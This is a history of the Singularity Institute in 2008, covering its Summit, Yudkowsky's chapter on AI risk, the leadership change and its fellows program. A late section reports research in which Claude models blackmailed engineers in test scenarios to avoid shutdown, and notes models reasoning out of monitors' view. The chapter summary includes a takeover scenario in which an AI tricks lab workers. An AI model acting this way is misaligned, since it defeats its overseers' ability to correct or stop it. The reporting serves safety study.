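# The Singularity Institute in 2008: the San Jose Summit, the AI-Foom debate and the change of leadership

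## The institute at the start of 2008 and its San Jose Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity concerned with what would happen if people built machines smarter than themselves. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2008 it had a handful of staff and a few rich donors, and it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. That year Yudkowsky published a book chapter on the dangers of AI, and by February 2009 the institute had a new president.

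### From building AI to making it safe

The founders set out to build an AI. Yudkowsky had already written a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and a strategy, "The Plan to Singularity". On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, SIAI gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

"Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the improved design to make further improvements. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't settle how fast this would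 happen. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that AI would go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in hours to months rather than decades. This is usually called a hard takeoff or "foom", after the sound of something going up in flames. The "Singularity" in the institute's name is a looser word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can say much about the future.

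"Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals and behavior are good for people. In the spring of 2001, when SIAI became a tax-exempt charity, he listed Friendly AI and AI designed to modify itself among its subjects of analysis, in a notice preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. According to Timelines, he came to see at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building the machine is the whole task only if sufficient intelligence leads it to behave decently. Otherwise, a self-improving AI with the wrong goals is a catastrophe, and somebody has to work out the goals before anyone builds it.

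SIAI's practical work roughly followed its founder's changing views. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and canceled it in 2003. From 2007 it stated its purpose on tax forms as "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI that can handle the whole range of mental work) and to foster a research community. The institute had talked about "Friendly" AI since its early days, and developing AI was still part of its stated purpose in 2008, when it was also helping to pay for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI.

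Tyler Emerson had been SIAI's executive director since March 2004 and still ran it in 2008. Under him the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Summit and gained the support of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, was director of research. Yudkowsky was a research fellow and did much of his writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, had started in November 2006. The blog was mainly about how human judgment goes wrong and how to correct it. Yudkowsky's essays there, later known as the Sequences, came to about a million words, and the blog also gave him readers for the institute's news.

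### Nine names, three salaries

A planning document from 9 January 2008 gives the closest view of SIAI at the start of the year. It is an early draft, version 0.1, with the word "Text" in place of whole passages. Someone later posted it in a forum comment, saying it came "practically from a non-existent version of SIAI". Its figures show only what the managers had in mind that January.

The institute then had a balance of $568,842. It planned to spend about $391,000: $188,000 on research, $75,000 on outreach, $78,000 on administration and $49,800 on operations. If that was a year's budget, as it seems to be, the balance would have lasted about seventeen months without new donations. The team list has nine people: Emerson, Goertzel, Yudkowsky, a chief administrative officer, and directors of open-source projects, outreach, partnerships, venture development and strategy. Most of them can't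 have been on the payroll, since SIAI paid only three salaries in 2008. That count comes from *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011), which took it from an earlier review of the tax filings.

Sotala put the institute's revenue for 2008 at $426,000. The nearest comparable body, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had around $711,000 for the twelve months from October 2008. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) reviews the institute's filings for 2002 to 2009, and SIAI ran a deficit only in 2008. The reviewer, who had no tie to the institute and ended up deciding to donate, interpreted the deficit as SIAI spending a surplus left over from 2007. Nothing suggests a crisis, but a deficit on that revenue means that SIAI spent more than $426,000, which is at least $35,000 above the January draft.

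Most of the money came from very few people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together, these gifts of $323,000 would have covered more than four fifths of the spending in the 2008 draft. Thiel had been important since the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists his foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000. The January plan aimed to broaden this narrow base to include paying members, foundations and companies. Selling conference tickets was another way to raise money from more people.

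### Tickets, seats and a matching offer

Emerson, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had founded the Summit at Stanford in 2006. The third Summit was held on Saturday 25 October 2008, from nine to five, at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Its theme was "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". Registration was limited to 500 places (Klein 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*), and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that all of them sold. The 2007 Summit, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, was larger, with about 600 people by Bailey's count (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*).

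The organizers announced a dense program of 21 people in eight hours, which left an average of under 23 minutes each even without breaks. Partner organizations helped attract attendees. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, offered its members a 15% discount in *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008), and Foresight Institute's *Singularity Summit 2008 to explore future of human technological progress* (2008) pointed readers to a separate workshop on emerging technology.

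"Yes, the registration costs actual money this year", Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). He explained that past Summits had done well in the media but badly at raising funds, so Emerson and the other organizers were trying a different approach. According to a commenter who evidently knew the plans, donors would add two dollars to every dollar of registration, so that SIAI collected three. Thiel was one of these donors, so the new model still relied partly on an existing funder.

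The 2007 Summit very probably sold tickets, which paid for about half of its reported cost of $101,577. *SIAI—An Examination* says the Summit was free until 2008, and one reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the institute had been "offering a free lunch last year". But another reader of the post wrote that ticket sales had brought in $50,000 in 2007, whereas SIAI and sponsors had covered the whole $110,000 cost of the 2006 Summit. A commenter who corrected this reader on the details of the donor matching did not dispute the $50,000. The tax filings also show income from the Summit beginning in 2007, though they don't separate tickets from sponsorship. *SIAI—An Examination* cites Yudkowsky's post for its statement, but he wrote there only that SIAI had "run free events before", which was true of 2006. The change in 2008 was that the organizers tried harder to make the event pay.

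### What people heard in San Jose

Modha (2008), who also spoke at the summit, describes the opening conversation in *Singularity Summit 2008* as the high point of the day. In it, Bob Pisani of the financial news channel CNBC talked with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose 1993 paper had made the Singularity famous. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), the fullest account by an attendee, reports that Vinge stood by his old forecast that the Singularity would come by 2030, "barring major human disasters". Vinge argued that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing it closer by improving things like computer interfaces in their own fields, mostly without knowing it and because each small improvement brought its own benefit. His account involved far more people than Good's, in which a machine redesigns itself. Vinge also thought that technology was improving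 too fast to forecast from trend lines, and recommended using scenarios instead.

Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, was the organizers' best evidence that industry took them seriously. In August, at Intel's developer forum, he had shown two robot prototypes and predicted that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. The Summit's press release said he would examine how plausible the Singularity was, but attenders' notes on his talk were mostly about chips. Wood heard him describe breakthroughs that would keep Moore's law going until at least 2020. The website Singularity Hub, whose summary The Daily Grail reprinted, reported that he promised at least ten more years, by which time computers would be at least 1,000 times more powerful. Moore's law alone would not produce that gain. It has the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, which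 gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while a factor of 1,000 needs a doubling every year. Either Rattner was counting gains from other sources, or the reporter overstated his claim.

Kurzweil extended the graphs from *The Singularity Is Near* to 2007 and argued that progress in information technology was still speeding up. He counted solar energy as an information technology. He said its output had doubled every year for twenty years and was eight doublings from meeting nearly all the world's energy needs. Eight doublings is a factor of 256, so he was extrapolating from well under one percent of demand to almost all of it.

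John Horgan, a science journalist, was the only outright skeptic in the accounts. He pointed to flat progress in nuclear fusion, infectious disease, the war on cancer, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness, and accused believers in the Singularity of "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science". Kurzweil answered that only technologies that become information sciences grow exponentially, and that medicine was becoming one. Wood found this persuasive, but one can say of any stalled field that it hasn't become an information science yet, so a lack of progress never counts against the theory. Pete Estep, whose foundation wanted to connect brains to external memory, called himself agnostic about a singularity within twenty years.

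At the Summit, Dharmendra Modha of IBM described a simulation of a rat brain running at a tenth of its natural speed. He expected a full-speed simulation of a human brain by 2018, but this did not happen. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT won applause with a video of her robot Leonardo inferring people's beliefs, including false ones, and acting on what it had inferred. Singularity Hub's reporter, however, called the day's demonstrations of machine emotion and social ability "downright pitiful". The economist James Miller said that people who expected the Singularity within their lifetimes would avoid danger, sign up to have their bodies frozen, and refuse long-term investments and long courses of study.

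According to these reports, 15 of the 21 people announced took part. The other six are the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the AI researchers Ruzena Bajcsy and Eric Baum, the entrepreneur Nova Spivack, Thiel, and Yudkowsky. Wood gave only highlights and Modha wrote only a few lines, so some or all of the six may also have spoken.

### What the institute got for its trouble

The Summit's clearest benefit was publicity. Wood left convinced that within a few years nobody would be able to present a business plan without a section on the Singularity. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that recordings of the Summits drew hundreds of thousands of online viewers. Less of this attention went to SIAI or its cause. In *Captured by Robots!*, Singh (2008) previewed the event for a San Jose weekly alongside a tattoo convention one block away. He called Kurzweil the "rock star" of the theory and never mentioned the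 institute. Neither Wood's write-up nor Singularity Hub's list of lessons mentions Friendly AI. The skeptics in the hall doubted that superhuman AI was coming, but there is no record of anyone asking whether it would be safe.

The Summit didn't make a surplus in its own right until 2010, so tickets and sponsors alone presumably didn't cover the costs of the 2008 event. The donors' matching may have made up the difference. *SIAI—An Examination* defends the Summit on the grounds that even a loss could have been worth it if the conference found future supporters.

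A member of the institute's staff, commenting under Sotala's comparison, argued that a conference aimed at the mainstream still brought in contacts who went on to do serious academic work, such as the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers is a good example, but only one, and nobody in that discussion named a researcher whom the 2008 Summit had brought to AI safety. In an exchange with SIAI on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), a critic argued that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The 2008 program supports the critic's point. Rattner, Breazeal and Dyson added to the event's prestige, but no report describes any of them taking up the institute's concern.

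Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, announced a new venture called Singularity University in his San Jose talk. Four years later it bought the Summit from SIAI. Joshua Fox welcomed the sale in a comment preserved on Timelines, writing that the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and had suited Singularity University better all along.

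## Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk

The risk from AI hardly came up in San Jose, but Yudkowsky published a chapter on it the same year. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" takes up pages 308–345 of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press volume with a foreword by the cosmologist Martin Rees. Yudkowsky's draft of the chapter, which MIRI hosts in a Korean translation, is dated 31 August 2006, and he was still revising the text in 2007.

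His other chapter in the book, on cognitive biases, reviews psychological research on systematic errors of judgment and applies it to thinking about catastrophes. He asked readers to start with that chapter, because many biases get worse when information is sparse. In both chapters he worries that people will destroy the world by mistake, since hardly anyone would do it knowingly. Michael Vassar later treated the two chapters as a model for the institute's research.

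### Why an AI need not think like a person

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because humans are nearly alike. To explain this similarity, Yudkowsky supposes that a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and that half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. A gene that is useless without the other nine gives almost nobody an advantage, so it can't spread until the others are common. Complex adaptations therefore end up in every member of a species, and individuals differ only in details. An AI has no such ancestry, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

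Knowing this doesn't stop people from picturing AIs as human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering the whole earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser extent.

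A related error is to infer what an AI will do from what it could do. Yudkowsky calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. The conclusion follows only if the superintelligence also has a motive to build them. He makes the same criticism of people who oppose AI because it could wipe out humanity and people who want it because it could cure diseases.

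Yudkowsky avoids human words like "want" by describing an AI as an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns, but can predict the arrival. Similarly, someone who knew a powerful AI's target could predict roughly where it would take the world, but without that knowledge could predict very little. An AI with the wrong target could kill people without hating them, since "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

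Some critics told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough machine would rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that this was the cheesecake fallacy again. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die, and an AI with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. It might still damage its goals by accident, so he suggested that it could check its changes by formal proof, as engineers do for chips with 155 million transistors. But a proof only shows that a design meets its specification, so people would still have to make sure the specification is right.

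### Technical failure, philosophical failure and the tanks

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping groups: technical failures, in which the system doesn't do what its makers intended, and philosophical failures, in which the system works as intended but the intention was wrong.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system its programmers favor. The early communists, he writes, were mostly idealists who expected workers to be happier and better off, but this factual prediction was false. An AI that reasons well could correct its programmers' factual mistakes, much as one built before Copernicus might work out that the Earth goes around the Sun. But it could not correct this mistake if they had made the political system its goal, because they would have given it a means instead of the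 end. Similarly, a programmer who wants a chess program to play better than he does has to make it search for winning moves rather than program in the moves himself.

Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and they had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the other half, and it got every photo right. The Pentagon then tried the network on photos of its own, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test didn't expose the mistake because the 100 photos they had held back had the same flaw.

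Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report of the story and that it may be apocryphal. It therefore illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

Yudkowsky criticized a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made in 2001. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to have that happiness as their built-in goal. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. He argued that a weak AI might be able to get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. The AI would pass every test during development and fail when it was too clever for anyone to correct.

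Hibbard answered that the tank network wasn't intelligent, whereas Yudkowsky's machine, which tiles the galaxy with smiley faces, would have to be brilliant in general and absurdly stupid about happiness. In Hibbard's later design, people's expressions of agreement would also keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This is a good objection to the smiley faces, which are a crude mistake for a superintelligence to make, but it is weaker against the general point. Yudkowsky replied that nobody hands the code to the AI to check and send back if it's wrong: "The code is the AI." A machine might fully understand what its makers meant and have no goal of doing it.

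### The reactor in the squash court

This would be less alarming if people had years to notice and fix a mistake, but Yudkowsky thought a sudden leap in intelligence was more likely than not. He cited the history of the first nuclear reactor in reply to people who pointed out that AI research had always been slow.

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team was building a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reaction in the pile depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team drew out the last control rod in stages. The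 radiation rose and leveled off each time until 3:25 p.m., when they pulled the rod out another foot and the radiation kept rising.

The multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that nearly all the neutrons from a fission appear within a ten-thousandth of a second, but for every 242 of these, 1.58 more appear about ten seconds later. The delayed neutrons raise the average to about a tenth of a second, which makes 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. (His figures actually give an average nearer 0.065 seconds and a doubling time of about 75 seconds, but his argument doesn't depend on this.) Without the delayed neutrons, a reaction with the same *k* would have doubled every tenth of a second.

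The reactor took years to build and then ran at the speed of nuclear reactions, which shows that slow research can produce something fast. It also shows that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect, since the physicists added material steadily and the pile's behavior changed completely when *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky compares an AI in which each self-improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more with one in which the average is 1.0006. The first series ends after about 1,700 improvements, while the second could continue indefinitely.

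The analogy holds only if improvements behave like neutrons. Neutrons are interchangeable, and Fermi's uranium didn't run low in the 28 minutes he let the reaction continue. Improvements to a program may get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which would push *k* back below 1. Some may need new chips or long experiments, in which case a generation would last months. Fermi could also calculate *k* in advance, which nobody in 2008 could do for an AI. Yudkowsky himself called the case "loosely analogous". The analogy refutes the claim that AI must be slow because AI research is slow, but it gives no reason to think that *k* for an AI is above 1.

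*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a much later retelling on the website If Anyone Builds It, emphasizes Fermi's knowledge more. The neutron flux rose about 16,000-fold that afternoon. According to the retelling, if some unknown effect had pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 on the way up, faster than anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone. It argues that Fermi was safe because his theory was good enough, and that AI researchers have no comparable theory.

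The chapter gives other reasons to expect a leap. Human ancestors went "from caves to skyscrapers" under steady selection and with no sudden jump in brain size, although "sudden" here means tens of thousands of years. People also misjudge the scale of intelligence by putting a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, when the two are almost indistinguishable on a scale that starts with an amoeba. An AI might therefore seem stupid until shortly before it overtook everyone.

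An AI that thinks fast would still depend on slow human hands to act in the world. Yudkowsky's answer was a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and tricks somebody into mixing the vials they send back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds better ones, and the whole process takes about a week. He had just warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, and this scenario has many details. His defense was that a cleverer mind would find another route if one was blocked. That may be so, but it means that showing one route to be impossible would never count against his argument.

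### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Plans that need everybody are hopeless, since one defector can ruin them. Plans that need a majority of voters or countries sometimes work but take decades. "Local" plans need only enough talent, will and money in one place. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

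The right plan for AI depends on what the first powerful AI could do. If it couldn't cause a global catastrophe alone, it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly, and governments could help by making researchers report their safety strategies. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI past some threshold could wipe out humanity or, if it was Friendly, stop any later AI from doing so. Only one project would then have to succeed, but it would have to do so on its first attempt and before anyone less careful reached the threshold.

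He argued for preparing for this harder case because the same preparations would work in the easier one, as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If no leap came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly. This argument is convincing for the technical work but less so for politics, because by his own account a majority takes decades to win, and a movement that waits to see whether there is a leap will start late. A local plan was also the only kind that an institute with three salaries could hope to carry out.

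### Goertzel's complaint

Yudkowsky thanks Ben Goertzel, SIAI's director of research in 2008, for comments on the chapter. In 2010 Goertzel published a criticism of what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AI was risky but couldn't find a proper argument for "very probably". Nobody at SIAI had set out and defended the premises, so he tried to reconstruct them himself.

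This criticism of the chapter is partly fair. Yudkowsky argues at length that an AI wouldn't automatically be friendly and that a leap is possible. He gives far less space to why an AI with some arbitrary goal would kill everyone, and relies mostly on the remark about atoms. His best reply is that the burden of proof is on the people building the AI, just as an engineer has to show that a bridge will stand. He also says that he assumes large leaps partly because doing so is cautious. These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't justify "very probably".

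In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, SIAI's short statement of its case from the same year, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion. That was one of the premises in dispute, so the paper didn't settle the matter. Fuller replies came later. In *New report*, Yudkowsky announced a paper on the intelligence explosion in 2013 and hoped that economists would work on the open problems it posed, so by his own account the subject was far from closed. He also listed his premises in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. One of them fills the gap in the chapter. A machine bent on making paperclips could use the atoms in people, so it would have less material if it left them alive. Caplan readily agreed with part of another premise, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of it too full of jargon to judge.

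### Technical failure in 2026

The tank story has no first-hand report behind it, but researchers have now documented the same kind of technical failure in far more capable systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They blamed a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, and although it had been good enough for chat, it did not carry over to these scenarios, where the models acted on their own with software tools.

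The models' written reasoning also supports Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard. In one example, a model went ahead with a plan to use a man's affair as leverage, even though its reasoning showed some awareness of what was wrong with the plan. It wrote that this could be considered blackmail, then argued that the stakes were high.

The obvious remedy, training on cases like the test, reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate, broader audits. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut the rate of bad behavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than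 the later Opus 4.5.

Other training carried over much better. A set of conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how it should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

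Yudkowsky was right that good results on familiar cases prove little. The findings count against a more pessimistic reading of the tank story, that a network trained on examples only ever learns some accidental feature of them. But they don't cover the case he feared most, an AI smarter than the people checking it. Kutasov and colleagues could find the fault and retrain the model, but they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

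Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was gloomier, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had worked best. Lindsey added that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch a bad plan. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered neural networks opaque and hard to make transparent, and he wanted builders to understand their AI thoroughly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to understand fully how such networks work, but over the past year it has put more of its effort into research that could help with safety within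 eighteen months.

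## A new president and the first Visiting Fellows

Tyler Emerson was still running the Singularity Institute when the Summit met in October 2008, and Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, names him first among its organizers. On 16 February 2009, Michael Vassar introduced himself as the institute's president in a post titled *Introducing Myself*. He wrote that he had been taking over the management for "the last few weeks" and that volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers should now contact him rather than Emerson. The handover therefore probably began in January, but no known document gives the day. MIRI's copy of the post calls the institute "MIRI" throughout, so somebody must have replaced the old name later.

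Vassar didn't say why Emerson was leaving. Neither Emerson nor the board seems to have published a reason, and it remains unknown.

When SIAI hired Emerson in March 2004, it said his focus was nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, according to Timelines. His job was to build a community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. While he was in charge, SIAI produced a blog, a series of interviews and an introductory video, in addition to holding the Summit and gaining Thiel's support.

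Vassar came from business too. He had an MBA from Drexel University and was leaving SirGroovy.com, a music licensing firm he had founded. Before that he had worked at the insurance broker Aon, in several laboratories and for the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. His first degree was in biochemistry, and he had co-written an analysis of the dangers of molecular manufacturing, which would build things atom by atom. He had supported SIAI since its founding, and in the summer of 2007 he raised a $200,000 challenge grant for it, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

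### OpenCog loses its sponsor

The clearest change under Vassar was to Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project. In January 2008 SIAI began paying two programmers to work on it, one full-time and one part-time, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. Goertzel's company Novamente donated code it had written between 2001 and 2007. That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in biology through Summer of Code, its program for open-source software.

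The students' tasks were much smaller than the project's aim of AI "at the human level and beyond", and they were useful whether or not OpenCog ever became intelligent. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) singles out Filip Maric, who rewrote the core of a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. His version turned the problem into a set of true-or-false conditions and searched for a way to satisfy them all, and it found the best parses faster than the old one. Another student moved a system for reasoning with probabilities from proprietary code into OpenCog, and two more worked on software for analyzing biological data.

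In October, 30 people came to an OpenCog developers' meeting in Mountain View, and according to the project's page, the Summit raised attendance. So Emerson's conference was helping to recruit for an AI project that his institute also funded.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalls that SIAI's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Vassar took over. He writes that he took the title of director of research while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and never directed any other research there. People occasionally talked about running the institute's research as a whole, but it didn't happen.

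SIAI sponsored OpenCog's Summer of Code again in 2009, when Goertzel announced nine students and still signed himself "Director of Research, SIAI". He gave up the title in 2010, after the institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, but stayed on as an adviser. He bore no obvious grudge and called the arrangement "perfectly ordinary" for a small, start-up-like organization.

Goertzel thought SIAI's researchers avoided practical AI work because they believed the "Scary Idea" he was criticizing. This fits the argument of Yudkowsky's chapter, but he had drafted it in 2006 and SIAI funded OpenCog anyway. Lack of money isn't an obvious explanation either, since revenue rose by almost half in 2009, to $628,000. The most likely explanation is that the new management took the argument more seriously than the old, but the evidence is mainly the timing and Goertzel's memory. Vassar's post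 doesn't mention OpenCog. In 2010 the institute changed the purpose on its tax forms from developing AI to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

### Putting numbers on the future

Vassar wanted the institute to do more research and publish more of it. He planned to recruit research fellows and give grants to outside scholars. He gave the example of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had won a prize from SIAI's Canadian branch for his work "Machine Super-Intelligence". He also planned to survey experts inside and outside universities on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The institute's list of papers and talks for 2009 includes no such survey.

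The plan closest to completion, a forecasting program later called The Uncertain Future, was not Vassar's idea. Work had started in early 2008 with SIAI funding, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), and the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* credits seven people with developing most of the program that summer. When Vassar wrote in February 2009, the algorithms were finished but not the interface. The website appeared around October, and SIAI announced it on 12 December.

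Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the program in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* at a conference in Spain that July. They complained that well-known futurists each described one future in detail, and that vivid details make a story seem more likely than it is. The program instead asks its user separate questions, such as how long Moore's law will last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war is. The user answers each one by drawing a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over all the possible values. The program shows the views of relevant experts beside the question, so someone who knows nothing about nuclear risk can adopt theirs.

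The program then combines the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a model that specifies which quantities depend directly on which others and can represent when things happen. It produces a spread of possible dates for human-level AI and for related technologies such as whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software.

Many users found that, by their own estimates, the future they considered most likely had a probability of less than 50%. A forecast that depends on six independent events, each with an 80% chance, has a 26% chance of being right. Two people who disagreed about AI could also compare their answers to find out which question divided them.

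This is useful for making a person's beliefs consistent, but it can't make them accurate. The user can change the numbers but not the structure of the model, so any important cause the designers left out is missing from every forecast. Rayhawk and colleagues called the model an early trial with many simplifications, and hoped to add more variables later.

### Fifteen people in a house

SIAI had begun a summer intern program in 2008, while Emerson was in charge, and several of the interns' projects continued into 2009. That spring the institute looked for more people through LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started in February. LessWrong had a temporary ban on discussing AI, so the institute claimed an exemption for its notice on the grounds that summer was coming. It asked capable, rational people interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something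 comparably bad, to contact Anna Salamon, who had helped write the forecasting program.

Fifteen people spent the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara. On 1 December 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon 2009) invited others to come at any time of year, for between a week and three months. SIAI would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but nothing else.

The December notice had nearly the same requirements as the spring one, but a different list of desirable traits. The spring list began with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". The December list put management experience, social skills and extraversion first, and added a legal background and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader. Perhaps a summer in one house had taught the organizers what they lacked. Salamon worried that talented people were staying away because they doubted their ability,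 and wrote that this "kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it".

She offered fellows a choice of projects. They could write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve itself and which goals would be foreign to human values. They could edit The Uncertain Future, plan a popular book, make videos or improve LessWrong's wiki. They could also study decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". She also wanted fellows who could build software, but specified that it should be "non-AI". Eighteen months earlier, SIAI had been sponsoring students to write code for a general AI.

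A software developer from Sweden who spent five weeks of vacation at the house in 2009 had also worried about not being talented enough. The developer ended up working on the Summit's website, The Uncertain Future and papers with two other participants, Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and spent the rest of the time reading, playing games, visiting San Francisco and talking about decision theory. Other participants were just as enthusiastic, and several said the conversations had taught them more than reading about the subject online. But they were commenting on recruitment notices, where anyone who had been bored had little reason to comment.

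Some people stayed a long time. Kaj Sotala interviewed one of them, Mike Blume, in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics, had come in the summer of 2009. When Sotala arrived as a fellow in 2010, Blume was looking after SIAI's computers and interning at a startup.

The program produced some papers quickly. *SIAI—An Examination* lists five by staff and fellows for 2009. Apart from the forecasting paper, Shulman wrote one on arms control and intelligence explosions and co-wrote two on machine ethics. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper on whether certain idealized AIs can calculate the expected value of their actions. Four of the five went to conferences on computing and philosophy, much as Salamon's call had recommended.

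By February 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month, and a few participants were receiving $1,500 a month on top of room and board. SIAI gave these figures to the charity evaluator GiveWell in a conversation recorded on Open Philanthropy's website. At that rate the program cost about $180,000 a year, slightly more than the combined salaries of Vassar, Yudkowsky and Salamon. The institute also reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's revenue, and later won court judgments for its repayment.

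### Fifteen papers and one citation

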